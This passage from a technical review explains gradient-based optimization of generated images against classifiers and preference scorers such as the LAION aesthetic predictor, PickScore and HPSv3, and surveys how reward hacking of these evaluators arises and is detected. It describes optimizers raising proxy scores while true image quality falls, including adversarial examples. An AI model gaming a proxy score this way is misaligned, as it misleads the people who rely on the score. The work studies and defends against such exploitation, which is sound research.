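# Optimizing generated images by gradient against learned classifiers and aesthetic scorers

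## Evaluators, gradients and image generators: the background

Gradient-based image optimization methods change an image, or the program that generates it, to raise a score from a trained neural network, called an *evaluator*. The evaluator might be a classifier that recognizes objects such as teapots, a model that predicts how much people will like a picture, or one that predicts which of two pictures they would choose. Its score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so standard software can compute how fast the score changes with each pixel value, and an optimizer can use those rates to adjust every pixel at once.

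People usually want a picture that actually shows a teapot, or one that viewers enjoy, rather than a high number for its own sake. The evaluator's number is a *proxy score* for that *true quality*, and raising the proxy score without improving the true quality is called reward hacking.

### How an evaluator turns an image into a number

The simplest case is a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained a typical early one on 1.2 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. The network's layers turn an image's pixel values into 1,000 class scores S₁, …, S₁₀₀₀. A final step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ). Training adjusts the network's weights until the labelled class tends to get a high probability. After training, either S_c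 or P_c can serve as a proxy score for whether an image shows class c.

That network's top guess differed from the label on 39.7% of validation images. Classifiers have since improved so much that the labels are a good part of the remaining problem. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained annotators rechecked the validation set and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. A third of the images show objects from several classes, and 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. The original label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the photograph. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that for nearly a third of the multi-object images, the label does not name the object that people pick as the main one. A classifier's accuracy therefore measures agreement with ImageNet's labels, which is close to, but not the same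 as, agreement with people.

The LAION aesthetic predictor gives a score for beauty instead of content. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and its founder wanted a way to pick the attractive images out of billions scraped from the web. As Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it, the model predicts how people would answer if asked how much they like an image, from 1 to 10. It does not work on pixels directly. It sits on top of CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and texts to vectors in a common space, so that a picture lands near a caption that fits it. IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* shows how little there is on top: five linear layers, with the nonlinear functions between them commented out. A chain of linear maps is itself one linear map, so the whole predictor reduces to

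s(I) = w · e(I) + b,

where e(I) is the image's CLIP vector, scaled to length one, and w and b are fixed numbers. Schuhmann also tried nonlinear versions, some with slightly lower prediction error, but preferred the way the linear one ranked LAION's images when he looked at the results.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the sources of the 428,632 training images. About 60% are photographs from an English-language competition site, with a median of 201 votes each. Another 34% are AI-generated pictures that 294 enthusiasts rated, mostly once per picture, and the rest are logo images with ratings from 18 volunteers. The competition voters judged photographs against a contest theme, while the other raters gave absolute scores, and the training pooled the two kinds of rating. In a collection of mostly Western paintings, the resulting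 model gives the median cityscape 5.97 and the median abstract painting 4.94, and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings reaches 6.

Preference models learn from comparisons. People see two images made from the same text prompt c and pick the better one, and the model learns a score s such that

P(people prefer x₁ to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(x₁, c) − s(x₂, c)))).

Training maximizes the probability that this formula assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Unlike the LAION predictor, these models also take the prompt as input, so an attractive image that doesn't match the prompt can score lower than a less attractive one that does.

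Four of them recur in the literature on image optimization:

- **ImageReward.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators to rank images for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs. The scorer is a fine-tuned BLIP, a vision-language network of the same general type as CLIP.
- **PickScore.** Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free image-generation app and logged which pictures its users kept. The training set holds 583,747 choices from 4,375 users. The score is the inner product of CLIP's text vector and image vector, times a constant.
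- **HPSv2.** Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, used the same kind of CLIP score but collected 798,090 choices, with pictures from nine generators as well as real photographs.
- **HPSv3.** Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, added newer generators and high-quality photographs, for 1.17 million comparisons, and replaced CLIP with a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen2-VL. The model outputs a mean and a spread for each image, which softens the effect of inconsistent annotations.

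Ma and colleagues tested all of these and the LAION predictor on the same four test sets. HPDv2 and HPDv3 are the datasets used to build HPSv2 and HPSv3. The figures are the percentage of human choices that each evaluator predicted.

| Test set | LAION predictor | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward's own | 57.4 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 56.8 | 61.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 72.8 |
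| HPDv2 | 76.8 | 74.0 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3 | 59.9 | 58.6 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 76.9 |

Some of these scorers predict people's preferences about as well as other people do. ImageReward's accuracy on its own test set is 65.1%, while annotators agree with one another 65.3% of the time. On HPDv2, Wu and colleagues found that one person matches another 78.1% of the time and matches the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 falls between the two. On Pick-a-Pic, human judges reached 68.0%, below PickScore. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, though they add that the judges, who were their friends and colleagues, didn't know what the original user had in mind when typing the prompt. On the same test, the LAION predictor does no better than chance, which is 56.8% rather than 50% because a predicted tie earns half a point when the user had a preference and a full point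 when the user also chose a tie.

The rows are not comparable because the results depend heavily on how close in quality the two images in a pair are. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, and 93.1% of the time when comparing the older, weaker GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Easy pairs like those with GLIDE probably explain much of the LAION predictor's fairly high score of 76.8% on HPDv2.

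Most of HPSv3's lead on HPDv3 comes from its bigger backbone rather than its larger and newer dataset. In Ma and colleagues' ablation, a CLIP model trained under the same conditions got only 63.5% on HPDv3, slightly below the older PickScore. The field has been moving toward bigger backbones. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists many recent evaluators that are multimodal language models, some of which use the probability of a particular answer, such as "yes", as their score. The older datasets are still in use. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits separate preference models to 631 individual Pick-a-Pic users, whereas the standard scores average over people who disagree.

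Most of the pictures in these tests are photographs or the ordinary output of generators. HPDv2 is a partial exception, because Wu and colleagues included in its test set 400 pictures each from VQGAN+CLIP and FuseDream, which make an image by optimizing it against CLIP. Within the limits above, evaluators are accurate on images like their training data, but these figures do not show how accurate they are on images unlike any in the test sets.

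### The input gradient

To a computer an image I is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A 448-by-448 colour image, the size HPSv3 trains on, has 602,112 of them. The *input gradient* of a score S is the list of its partial derivatives with respect to those numbers:

g = (∂S/∂I₁, ∂S/∂I₂, …, ∂S/∂Iₙ).

Backpropagation computes the gradient. The network first computes the score from the image, and then backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer from the score back to the pixels. One backward pass yields all n derivatives. People have *gradient access* to the evaluator if they can run this calculation, rather than only submit images and read the scores.

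For a small change δ to the image, the score changes by roughly g · δ. One step of gradient ascent uses this by moving each pixel value in proportion to its own derivative:

I ← I + ηg,

with a small step size η. Take a toy image of three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), with gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and η = 0.1. The new image is (0.70, 0.10, 0.95), and the predicted rise in the score is 2 × 0.20 + (−1) × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525. The middle value went down because its derivative is negative. The prediction holds only near the starting image, so the optimizer recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again, often hundreds of times.

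The same derivatives can also be used without changing the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a *saliency map* displays the size of each pixel's derivative as brightness, so the pixels with the most influence on the class score stand out.

By the chain rule, the gradient for the LAION predictor is g = Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the CLIP vector e(I) with respect to the pixels. The vector w is the same for every picture, so the gradient varies between pictures only through CLIP, which was trained on captions and not on ratings of beauty.

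Training a network uses the same backward pass. The chain rule gives the score's derivatives with respect to both the image and the network's weights θ. Training updates the weights using a great many fixed images. Image optimization, as Simonyan and colleagues point out, keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image instead. They started with a blank image and used gradient ascent to increase the class score S_c minus a penalty on large pixel values. They chose S_c over the probability P_c because an optimizer can also raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other classes, and optimizing P_c produced less clear pictures.

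### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in this literature are diffusion models, Stable Diffusion among them. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Ding and Jin (2024), in *Generative Diffusion Modeling*, write the corruption of a clean image x₀ as

xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and t counts noise levels. As t grows, aₜ shrinks towards zero and bₜ grows towards one, until practically nothing of the picture is left. During training the network receives xₜ, the level t and usually a text prompt, and learns to output an estimate ε̂ of the noise in the mixture.

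To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the levels. At each one the network estimates the noise, and rearranging the formula above gives a prediction of the finished image:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − bₜε̂) / aₜ.

At high noise levels the prediction x̂₀ is poor, because many different pictures are compatible with the same noisy xₜ and x̂₀ approximates their average, which is a blur. The sampler therefore mixes x̂₀ with noise again at the next lower level, xₜ₋₁ = aₜ₋₁x̂₀ + bₜ₋₁ε̂, and makes a new prediction from the result. (This is the deterministic version; others add a little fresh noise at each step.) Details become clearer as the noise level falls, and after perhaps 50 steps x̂₀ is the finished picture.

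The predicted clean image, x̂₀, matters because an evaluator trained on finished images works poorly on noisy ones, and x̂₀ is the closest thing to a finished image available in the middle of sampling.

Stable Diffusion carries out these steps on a compressed version of the image, its *latent*, which greatly reduces computation (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*). A decoder network turns the final latent into pixels. The decoder is differentiable too, so an evaluator's gradient can pass back through it.

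### Where the evaluator's gradient can act

A generator with weights θ turns starting noise z and a prompt c into an image, which the evaluator scores. Because both the generator and the evaluator are differentiable, backpropagation can compute the gradient of the score with respect to whichever quantity the optimizer is allowed to change.

Backpropagation can stop at the pixels, in which case no generator is needed and the update is the gradient-ascent step above. It can also continue through every denoising step to the starting noise z, which is then optimized so that the unchanged generator produces a high-scoring picture. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) cites DOODL as an example of noise optimization. Pixel and noise optimization are both called *input-space optimization* because they leave the weights of the evaluator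 and any generator unchanged.

The gradient can act on the denoising steps. At each noise level, the sampler computes how the score changes with the current noisy image and shifts the step in the direction that raises the score. This is called *guidance*, or *classifier guidance* when the evaluator is a classifier. Clark and colleagues describe getting a usable score from a partly denoised image either by training a special evaluator on noisy images or by applying an ordinary one to x̂₀, the predicted clean image.

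The backward pass can instead end at the generator's weights θ. The generator produces images for many prompts, the evaluator scores them, and the optimizer changes the weights so that the generator's ordinary output scores higher. This is called *reward-gradient fine-tuning*, and its best-known forms are DRaFT (Clark et al.) and ReFL (Xu et al.).

These options differ in who carries out the optimization and when. Input-space optimization and guidance start afresh with every picture. Clark and colleagues note that DOODL is much slower than their own method at producing an image, because it must repeat its search for each prompt and each evaluator. As a rough estimate, if a sampler takes 50 denoising steps and the search for good starting noise takes 100 rounds, one picture requires 5,000 forward calls to the denoising network, plus the backward passes, while plain sampling needs only 50 forward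 calls. Guidance needs less computation because it adds its gradient calculations to a single sampling run, but it must repeat them in every run. With either method, the user can switch to another evaluator for the next picture, or use none.

Fine-tuning requires extra computation only once, during training. The generator then produces each image at its normal speed without the evaluator, and the optimization affects its output for every prompt, including prompts not used in training.

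## What counts as exploiting an evaluator, and how it is detected

For an image x made from a prompt c, let r(x, c) be the proxy score and r*(x, c) the true quality. *Exploitation*, or reward hacking, occurs when r rises during optimization while r* stalls or falls.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. If the optimizer may choose any randomized behaviour, only trivial proxies meet this condition, such as a constant or a rescaled version of the true reward. Practically every evaluator is therefore hackable in principle, so it is more useful to ask whether a particular optimization has hacked it.

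*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward r* over the behaviour of some *base policy*, which for images would be the unmodified generator. Hacking then means that optimizing the proxy brings the average true reward below the base policy's. The correlation requirement excludes maximizing −r*, which produces terrible pictures but is not hacking, because −r* was never a reasonable stand-in for r*. By this definition, the LAION predictor hardly counts as a proxy for the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, since it does no better than chance at predicting them.

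Laidlaw and colleagues set a stricter threshold than "stalls or falls". In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator FLUX.2-dev on a single preference model. The score kept rising while quality levelled off and then declined. If people in such a run preferred the tuned generator to the original in 60% of comparisons after 100 steps and 55% after 200, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this hacking, since the result still beats the starting point. But the last 100 steps would have made the pictures worse while the score rose, which matters when deciding when to stop training.

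### Borderline cases

Overfitting to prompts differs from exploiting the evaluator. An overfitted generator gets a high evaluator score r on its training prompts but a low one on new prompts, so testing on new prompts detects it. That test doesn't detect exploitation, because the error is in the evaluator and r stays high.

Loss of variety is harder to classify. Clark and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the LAION predictor with 45 animal names as prompts, and the generator eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring image each time. They call this reward hacking. But if r* judges one picture at a time, and each picture is as good as before, this isn't exploitation by the definition above. A user who asks for four pictures and gets the same one four times is still worse off, but variety is a property of the set, so it is clearer to report its loss separately.

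By contrast, a generator that answers every prompt with the same beautiful picture is clearly exploiting the LAION predictor. The predictor never receives the prompt c, so it would give the picture the same high score each time. But r* depends on c, and a beautiful lion is a bad answer to "a bowl of fruit".

People may welcome some changes, such as stronger colours. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) fine-tuned two inpainting models, which fill in a masked part of an image, on pairs of pictures that an evaluator had ranked. HPSv2 gave higher scores to bright, detailed, vivid pictures, and PickScore to dimmer, plainer ones. The paper reports that training on HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant colours unnaturally vivid, but made FLUX.1 Fill's plain pictures more pleasing. A natural reading is that r keeps rising with saturation while r* rises to a peak and then falls, so an evaluator's bias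 towards colour does no harm until the optimizer passes that peak.

It is uncertain how far BrushNet went past that point. The judgement about its colours is based on looking at examples. In *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the work, GPT-4's ratings rose slightly even for BrushNet trained on HPSv2, from 79.4 to 79.9 on one benchmark. Training on PickScore raised them to 82.7.

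"Welcome" also depends on whose judgement r* stands for. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 ordinary captions to describe deliberately unattractive pictures, for example with poor lighting or distorted objects. In one of their examples, HPSv3 gives 0.17 to a noisy, badly lit image that matches the request and 11.56 to a pretty one that ignores it. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a milder case, where HPSv3 scores a colour image above the black-and-white one that the prompt specified. Guo and colleagues don't regard such scores as a technical failure, because the evaluator predicts general preference, as its developers intended. They note that HPSv3's training data leaves out pairs on which annotators disagreed. A generator that beautifies such requests has improved if r* means average taste, but has exploited the evaluator if r* means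 what this user asked for. Anyone who reports exploitation therefore has to say which they mean.

### Invisible changes, meaningless images and visible shortcuts

An *adversarial example* is a natural image that an optimizer has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network's output changes a lot. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) states the version that concerns quality scores:

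maximize r(x′) subject to dist(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where x is the original, x′ the altered image and ε a limit on the distance between them. The attack succeeds only if the score rises and the visual quality does not. True quality stalls here and doesn't fall, since nobody can see a difference. It is exploitation by the definition above, though not by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold.

This vulnerability has been known since at least 2017, when *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction* used gradients to make invisible changes to photographs that led an aesthetic model to rate them slightly better or worse. Scores could be lowered further than they could be raised, and in fewer steps. Evaluators also differ in how vulnerable they are. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023) attacked 15 quality metrics in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*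 and found some highly resistant.

A classifier can label an image "teapot" with high probability even when the image looks like static or a repeating texture. Such an image need not start from a photograph or stay close to one. This is possible because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include no "none of these" and the softmax depends only on differences between class scores. If the teapot score exceeds each of the other 999 by 10, the teapot probability is 1 / (1 + 999e⁻¹⁰), or about 96%, whatever the picture looks like. A viewer would judge the image's true quality to be near zero, so a glance is enough to detect the exploit.

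With a visible shortcut, the picture still shows something sensible but has too much of whatever the evaluator rewards. *GDRO* (2026) describes a generator whose score depended on whether text-recognition software could read the words in the picture. Training enlarged and straightened the lettering until the score reached its maximum of 1.0. By then, the text dominated the image, detail had disappeared and the picture no longer matched the prompt. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of a tuned generator and repeatedly found unrequested, garbled writing and photographic realism in place of the illustration style named in the prompt.

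A viewer can spot garbled text in a single image but often can't spot drift towards realism, because one image doesn't show how much realism is too much. Ban and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model compare each new image with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first or second image.

### Asking people

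The definition refers to human judgement, so the obvious test is to have people choose between images from before and after the optimization. If r has risen but people prefer the "before" image, that indicates exploitation. A tie also indicates exploitation if r has risen a great deal.

Such tests cost money, so most are small. The question they ask raters also determines which r* they measure. In *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) asked annotators mainly whether images matched their prompts, and adjusted an evaluator to agree with the answers. Reinforcement learning on that evaluator then produced images that matched their prompts much better but looked somewhat worse. They suspect the choice of question caused this.

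Raters also have biases that changing the question does not remove. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told the participants that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, which should be equal in image fidelity, people ranked faces higher when they considered them more attractive. The effect was weaker but still present when the instructions asked about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference. Mannering and colleagues then used the same votes to simulate a leaderboard that matched attractive AI faces against less attractive real ones. The AI faces led by about 124 Elo points, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. The study covered only faces, and the simulation used a deliberately wide gap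 in attractiveness. Still, a generator could score higher in a human test by making everyone more attractive, and the test would record the gain as better image quality.

Many researchers replace human raters with a large AI model. Ban and colleagues used two and published both sets of results. For FLUX.2-dev tuned on PickScore alone, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the tuned generator's images over the original's 46% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 52% of the time. For the version tuned on Ban and colleagues' own preference model, the figures were 51% and 42%. With 1,000 prompts, sampling error is roughly three percentage points either way, so for each version one judge's results show a clear loss and the other's show no clear difference.

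### Asking another evaluator

A *held-out evaluator* is one that the optimizer did not use. If the optimized score rises and the held-out score doesn't, the gain is suspect. Clark and colleagues, for example, trained on HPSv2 and checked with PickScore.

The weakness is shared error. Write the two scores as

s₁ = r* + u + e₁ and s₂ = r* + u + e₂,

where u is an error common to both evaluators and e₁ and e₂ are peculiar to each. An optimizer can raise s₁ through any of its three terms. If s₂ rises too, then e₁ was not the whole story, but the common cause may be r* or u, and the two scores cannot tell them apart.

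u is probably large. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from OpenCLIP-H, and the LAION predictor also uses CLIP, so an image pattern that confuses CLIP can mislead all three. A different backbone helps only with errors that come from the backbone. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and correlated the strength of each edit with the evaluators' scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52), although HPSv3 doesn't use CLIP. Plain CLIP showed no such preference. This error seems to come from the human votes, so a held-out evaluator and a panel of raters can share it.

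However, evaluators that share a backbone can still disagree enough for held-out scores to reveal exploitation. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 400 steps of training on CLIP's text-match score alone raised that score by 7.3%, while HPS fell by 2.8% and HP, another CLIP-based preference score, fell by 4.4%.

The same work warns against relying on averages, because a large gain on some images can hide losses on others. Its *Joint Domination Rate* is the share of images that score higher than the original generator's on every evaluator. Even with the training method the paper proposes, the rate was 48.0% for two evaluators and 17.1% for four. If changes were random and the evaluators independent, the rate for four would be about 6%.

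A held-out score can also fall without exploitation. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones, then generated images from both with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. They regard the images from the detailed prompts as better, but CLIP's score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's from 0.955 to 0.914. HPS and PickScore fell by less than half a percent. The score from the LAION predictor, which does not take the prompt as input, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

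They explain this paradox by treating CLIP's score as a ratio of information:

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) · I(v)),

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) that in the image, and I(v; t) what the two have in common. Say the text holds 4 units, the image 9, and they share 3. The score is 3 / √36 = 0.50. A richer image might hold 16 units and share 3.5 with the text, which gives 3.5 / √64 = 0.44. The picture covers more of the prompt and still scores lower, because it also contains much that the prompt never mentioned. The formula is a heuristic and not a derivation from how CLIP works, but it fits the pattern.

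The evidence is incomplete, since Ba and colleagues report no human ratings of the detailed-prompt images. In another of their tests, HPSv2 scored such images above the pictures that Pick-a-Pic users had preferred. It did so in 72% of pairs, and PickScore did so in 75%. The users' pictures came from other, often older generators, so a difference in overall quality may have outweighed the penalty for detail. The paradox is best established for plain text-match scores, on images from one strong generator. Those scores can also rise during exploitation. On a task that rewarded the presence of requested objects, *GDRO* found that a text-match score rose as the hacking got worse, and left that score out of its check.

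### Measuring variety

Diversity measures compare images with one another, usually by the distance between their pixels or between a network's features for them. They can detect a collapse that per-image scores miss, but they do not distinguish useful differences from useless ones. When Clark and colleagues added LPIPS, a feature-based distance, to the training objective, the images became more varied, but they had lower aesthetic scores and looked overly stylized. Plain pixel distance did not work satisfactorily either.

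### Testing evaluators on known failures

Researchers can also test an evaluator before anyone optimizes against it, using images whose faults people have already labelled. An early example is TIA2, a benchmark Kim and colleagues published in 2024. It has 550 prompts with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images each, and three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt. For each evaluator, Kim and colleagues calculated the probability that a matching image outscored a non-matching one, so 0.5 is chance. On prompts that specify a number of objects, the results were 0.57 for BLIP-2 (a general vision-language model), 0.60 for CLIP, 0.66 for ImageReward and 0.73 for PickScore.

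When BLIP-2 scores were used to select the highest-scoring of 16, 64 or 256 images per prompt, the selected images got visibly worse as the number of candidates grew. Exploitation can therefore occur without a gradient. However, TIA2 provides little evidence about beauty, and its images are the ordinary output of an old generator.

Hong and colleagues' generators kept producing duplicated limbs, warped objects and merged bodies while the scores rose. To test whether evaluators missed these artifacts, they collected 202 pairs of images. Each pair had one clean image and one with such artifacts, both made for the same prompt. They counted how often each evaluator gave the clean image the higher score, with ties counting as half.

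| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| LAION predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |

Coin flips would favour the clean image in about 87 to 115 of the 202 pairs 95% of the time. HPS falls within that range, and the LAION predictor falls slightly below it, favouring the flawed images. UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that outputs a score, rarely scored the flawed image higher but gave both images the same score in almost half the pairs. Hong and colleagues selected the pairs to study this one fault, so the percentages do not show how often it matters in ordinary use. They do show that standard accuracy figures reveal little about it. HPSv2 predicts 83% of human choices on HPDv2, yet its score does almost nothing to steer an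 optimizer away from a third arm.

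## What a gradient gives an optimizer that a score does not

An optimizer can exploit an evaluator's errors without a gradient, but a gradient changes how far it can get with a given amount of computation and, with some evaluators, which errors it finds.

### The cost of a slope

A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values. An optimizer that only has scores can estimate the slope of the score for each value by changing that value slightly and scoring the image again. This method, *finite differences*, takes 786,432 evaluations, plus one for the unchanged image. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one forward and one backward pass. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) says this takes less than six times the computation of a single evaluation, and typically two to three times. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says four to five times is common. If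 one evaluation takes a hundredth of a second, finite differences need more than two hours to compute one gradient, and backpropagation needs less than 0.06 seconds.

Backpropagation takes so little computation because the derivatives share most of their intermediate results. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov et al., 2026) illustrates this with a product of n numbers, x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The derivative with respect to each number is the product of all the others, so computing each one separately takes about n² multiplications. But each derivative is also a running product from the left times a running product from the right, which can be shared between derivatives. With four numbers, the derivative with respect to x₃ is (x₁x₂) · x₄, and the forward pass has already computed x₁x₂. Backpropagation automatically reuses results like this in any program built from simple differentiable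 operations.

Backpropagating through the evaluator uses much more memory than scoring alone, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass. It also requires the evaluator's program and weights, so it can't be done when the score comes from a human rater or a remote service that returns only a number.

Without a gradient, an optimizer can still change all the values at once in a random direction. If g is the gradient and u is a random direction of length one, the slope along u is g · u. The squares of u's components along any d perpendicular axes add up to one, and each square averages 1/d because u is equally likely to point in any direction. One of these axes can point along g, so the slope along u is typically about 1/√d of the full slope, or 1/887 for this image. Half of all random directions lead downhill. Combining m random directions recovers about √(m/d)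 of the full slope as long as m is much smaller than d, so even 10,000 directions give only about 11%.

Theory shows that some penalty of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. For smooth convex functions, the best gradient methods need on the order of √(LR²/ε) gradients, where L limits how fast the slope can change, R is the distance from the start to the best point, and ε is the acceptable shortfall. Gasnikov and colleagues report that methods using only exact function values need about n times as many calls over a wide range of accuracies, where n is the number of variables, and that no algorithm can remove this factor. They also warn that the factor depends on the details of the problem, and it shrinks to √n under a different assumption about where the best point lies.

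Image evaluators are not convex, and optimizers often do better in practice than the worst case. Gasnikov and colleagues point to MeZO, which fine-tunes language models using forward passes alone. It works with around a billion parameters, even though a penalty proportional to n would make it unworkable at that size. One hypothesis is that the score depends mainly on a much smaller number of directions, called the *effective dimension*.

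### Best-of-n and its KL divergence

The simplest optimizer that uses only scores is *best-of-n*, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Comparing it with gradient ascent requires a common measure of how far each method moves the output away from the generator's ordinary images. Researchers usually use the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) over samples from q, where p is the original distribution and q is the optimized one. It is measured in nats.

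For best-of-n there is a formula. Replace each sample's score by its rank, a number u between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of ordinary samples scoring lower. Ordinary samples have ranks spread evenly, with density 1. The highest of n ranks has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

KL = E[ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹)] = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u for the highest rank is −1/n. Best-of-10 costs 1.4 nats and best-of-10,000 costs 8.2. At large n, each further nat requires almost three times as many samples.

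In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed that this widely used formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. If a generator has just two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-n returns the better one nearly every time as n grows. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice among the n samples, as is normal with images. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound by another route. Beirami and colleagues say that this derivation also covers continuous outputs, such as those of diffusion models.

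### A worked example

Suppose a generator's images are lists of 786,432 independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the proxy score is the image's position z along one fixed direction. Real images are nothing like this, but every quantity in this example has a formula. Among ordinary samples, z is also a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Best-of-10,000 reaches z = 3.85 on average.

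The gradient has length one and points along the fixed direction at every image. An image's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared values, is close to √786,432 ≈ 887, so moving 1% of that norm along the gradient raises z by about 8.9. If the fixed direction involves all the values about equally, each value changes by a hundredth of its typical size, and every change raises the score. Applying the move to every sample shifts the whole distribution by 8.9 without changing its shape. The KL divergence from the original distribution is half the square of the shift, or about 39 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁸ samples to raise z by the same amount.

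Now let true quality be 0.3z − 0.025z². It rises to a peak of 0.9 at z = 6, falls back to zero at z = 12 and reaches −4 at z = 20.

| z reached | Gradient move, as share of image norm | Samples for best-of-n | KL of gradient move | KL of best-of-n | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.85 | 0.43% | 10⁴ | 7.4 | 8.2 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.68% | 6 × 10⁸ | 18 | 19 | 0.90 |
| 8.9 | 1.0% | 10¹⁸ | 39 | 41 | 0.69 |
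| 12 | 1.4% | 10³² | 72 | 74 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.3% | 10⁸⁸ | 200 | 202 | −4 |

Best-of-10,000 sampling stops while quality is still rising. Gradient ascent reaches the quality peak just as easily, but the proxy score doesn't show where the peak is, and a slightly longer move goes past it. A move of 2.3% of the norm gives the highest proxy score in the table, but the pictures are much worse than the generator's original ones.

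In this linear case, the gradient needs slightly less KL than best-of-n to reach any given z, and the quality at that z is practically the same. Stopping the gradient move at 0.43% of the norm gives the same result as best-of-10,000, with one backward pass instead of 10,000 evaluations. Raising z from 3.85 to 8.9 takes a gradient move a little more than twice as long, whereas best-of-n needs about 10¹⁴ times as many samples. Best-of-n is safer here only because optimizing too far with it would take an impractical number of samples.

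Best-of-n also uses scores inefficiently. In this example, finite differences would find the right direction with 786,433 evaluations, and an optimizer could then move any distance along it. Moving far efficiently therefore requires knowing a good direction, and a gradient is the fastest but not the only way to find one.

The KL columns are so close because both methods are near a general limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that if rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no method limited to a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). This applies to any Gaussian score, including z. Shifting the distribution by z, with a KL divergence of z²/2, meets the limit exactly, and best-of-n comes close.

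### Overoptimization with scores alone

The rise and fall of quality in this example resembles what Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements cost too much for a study of this size, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized answers against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

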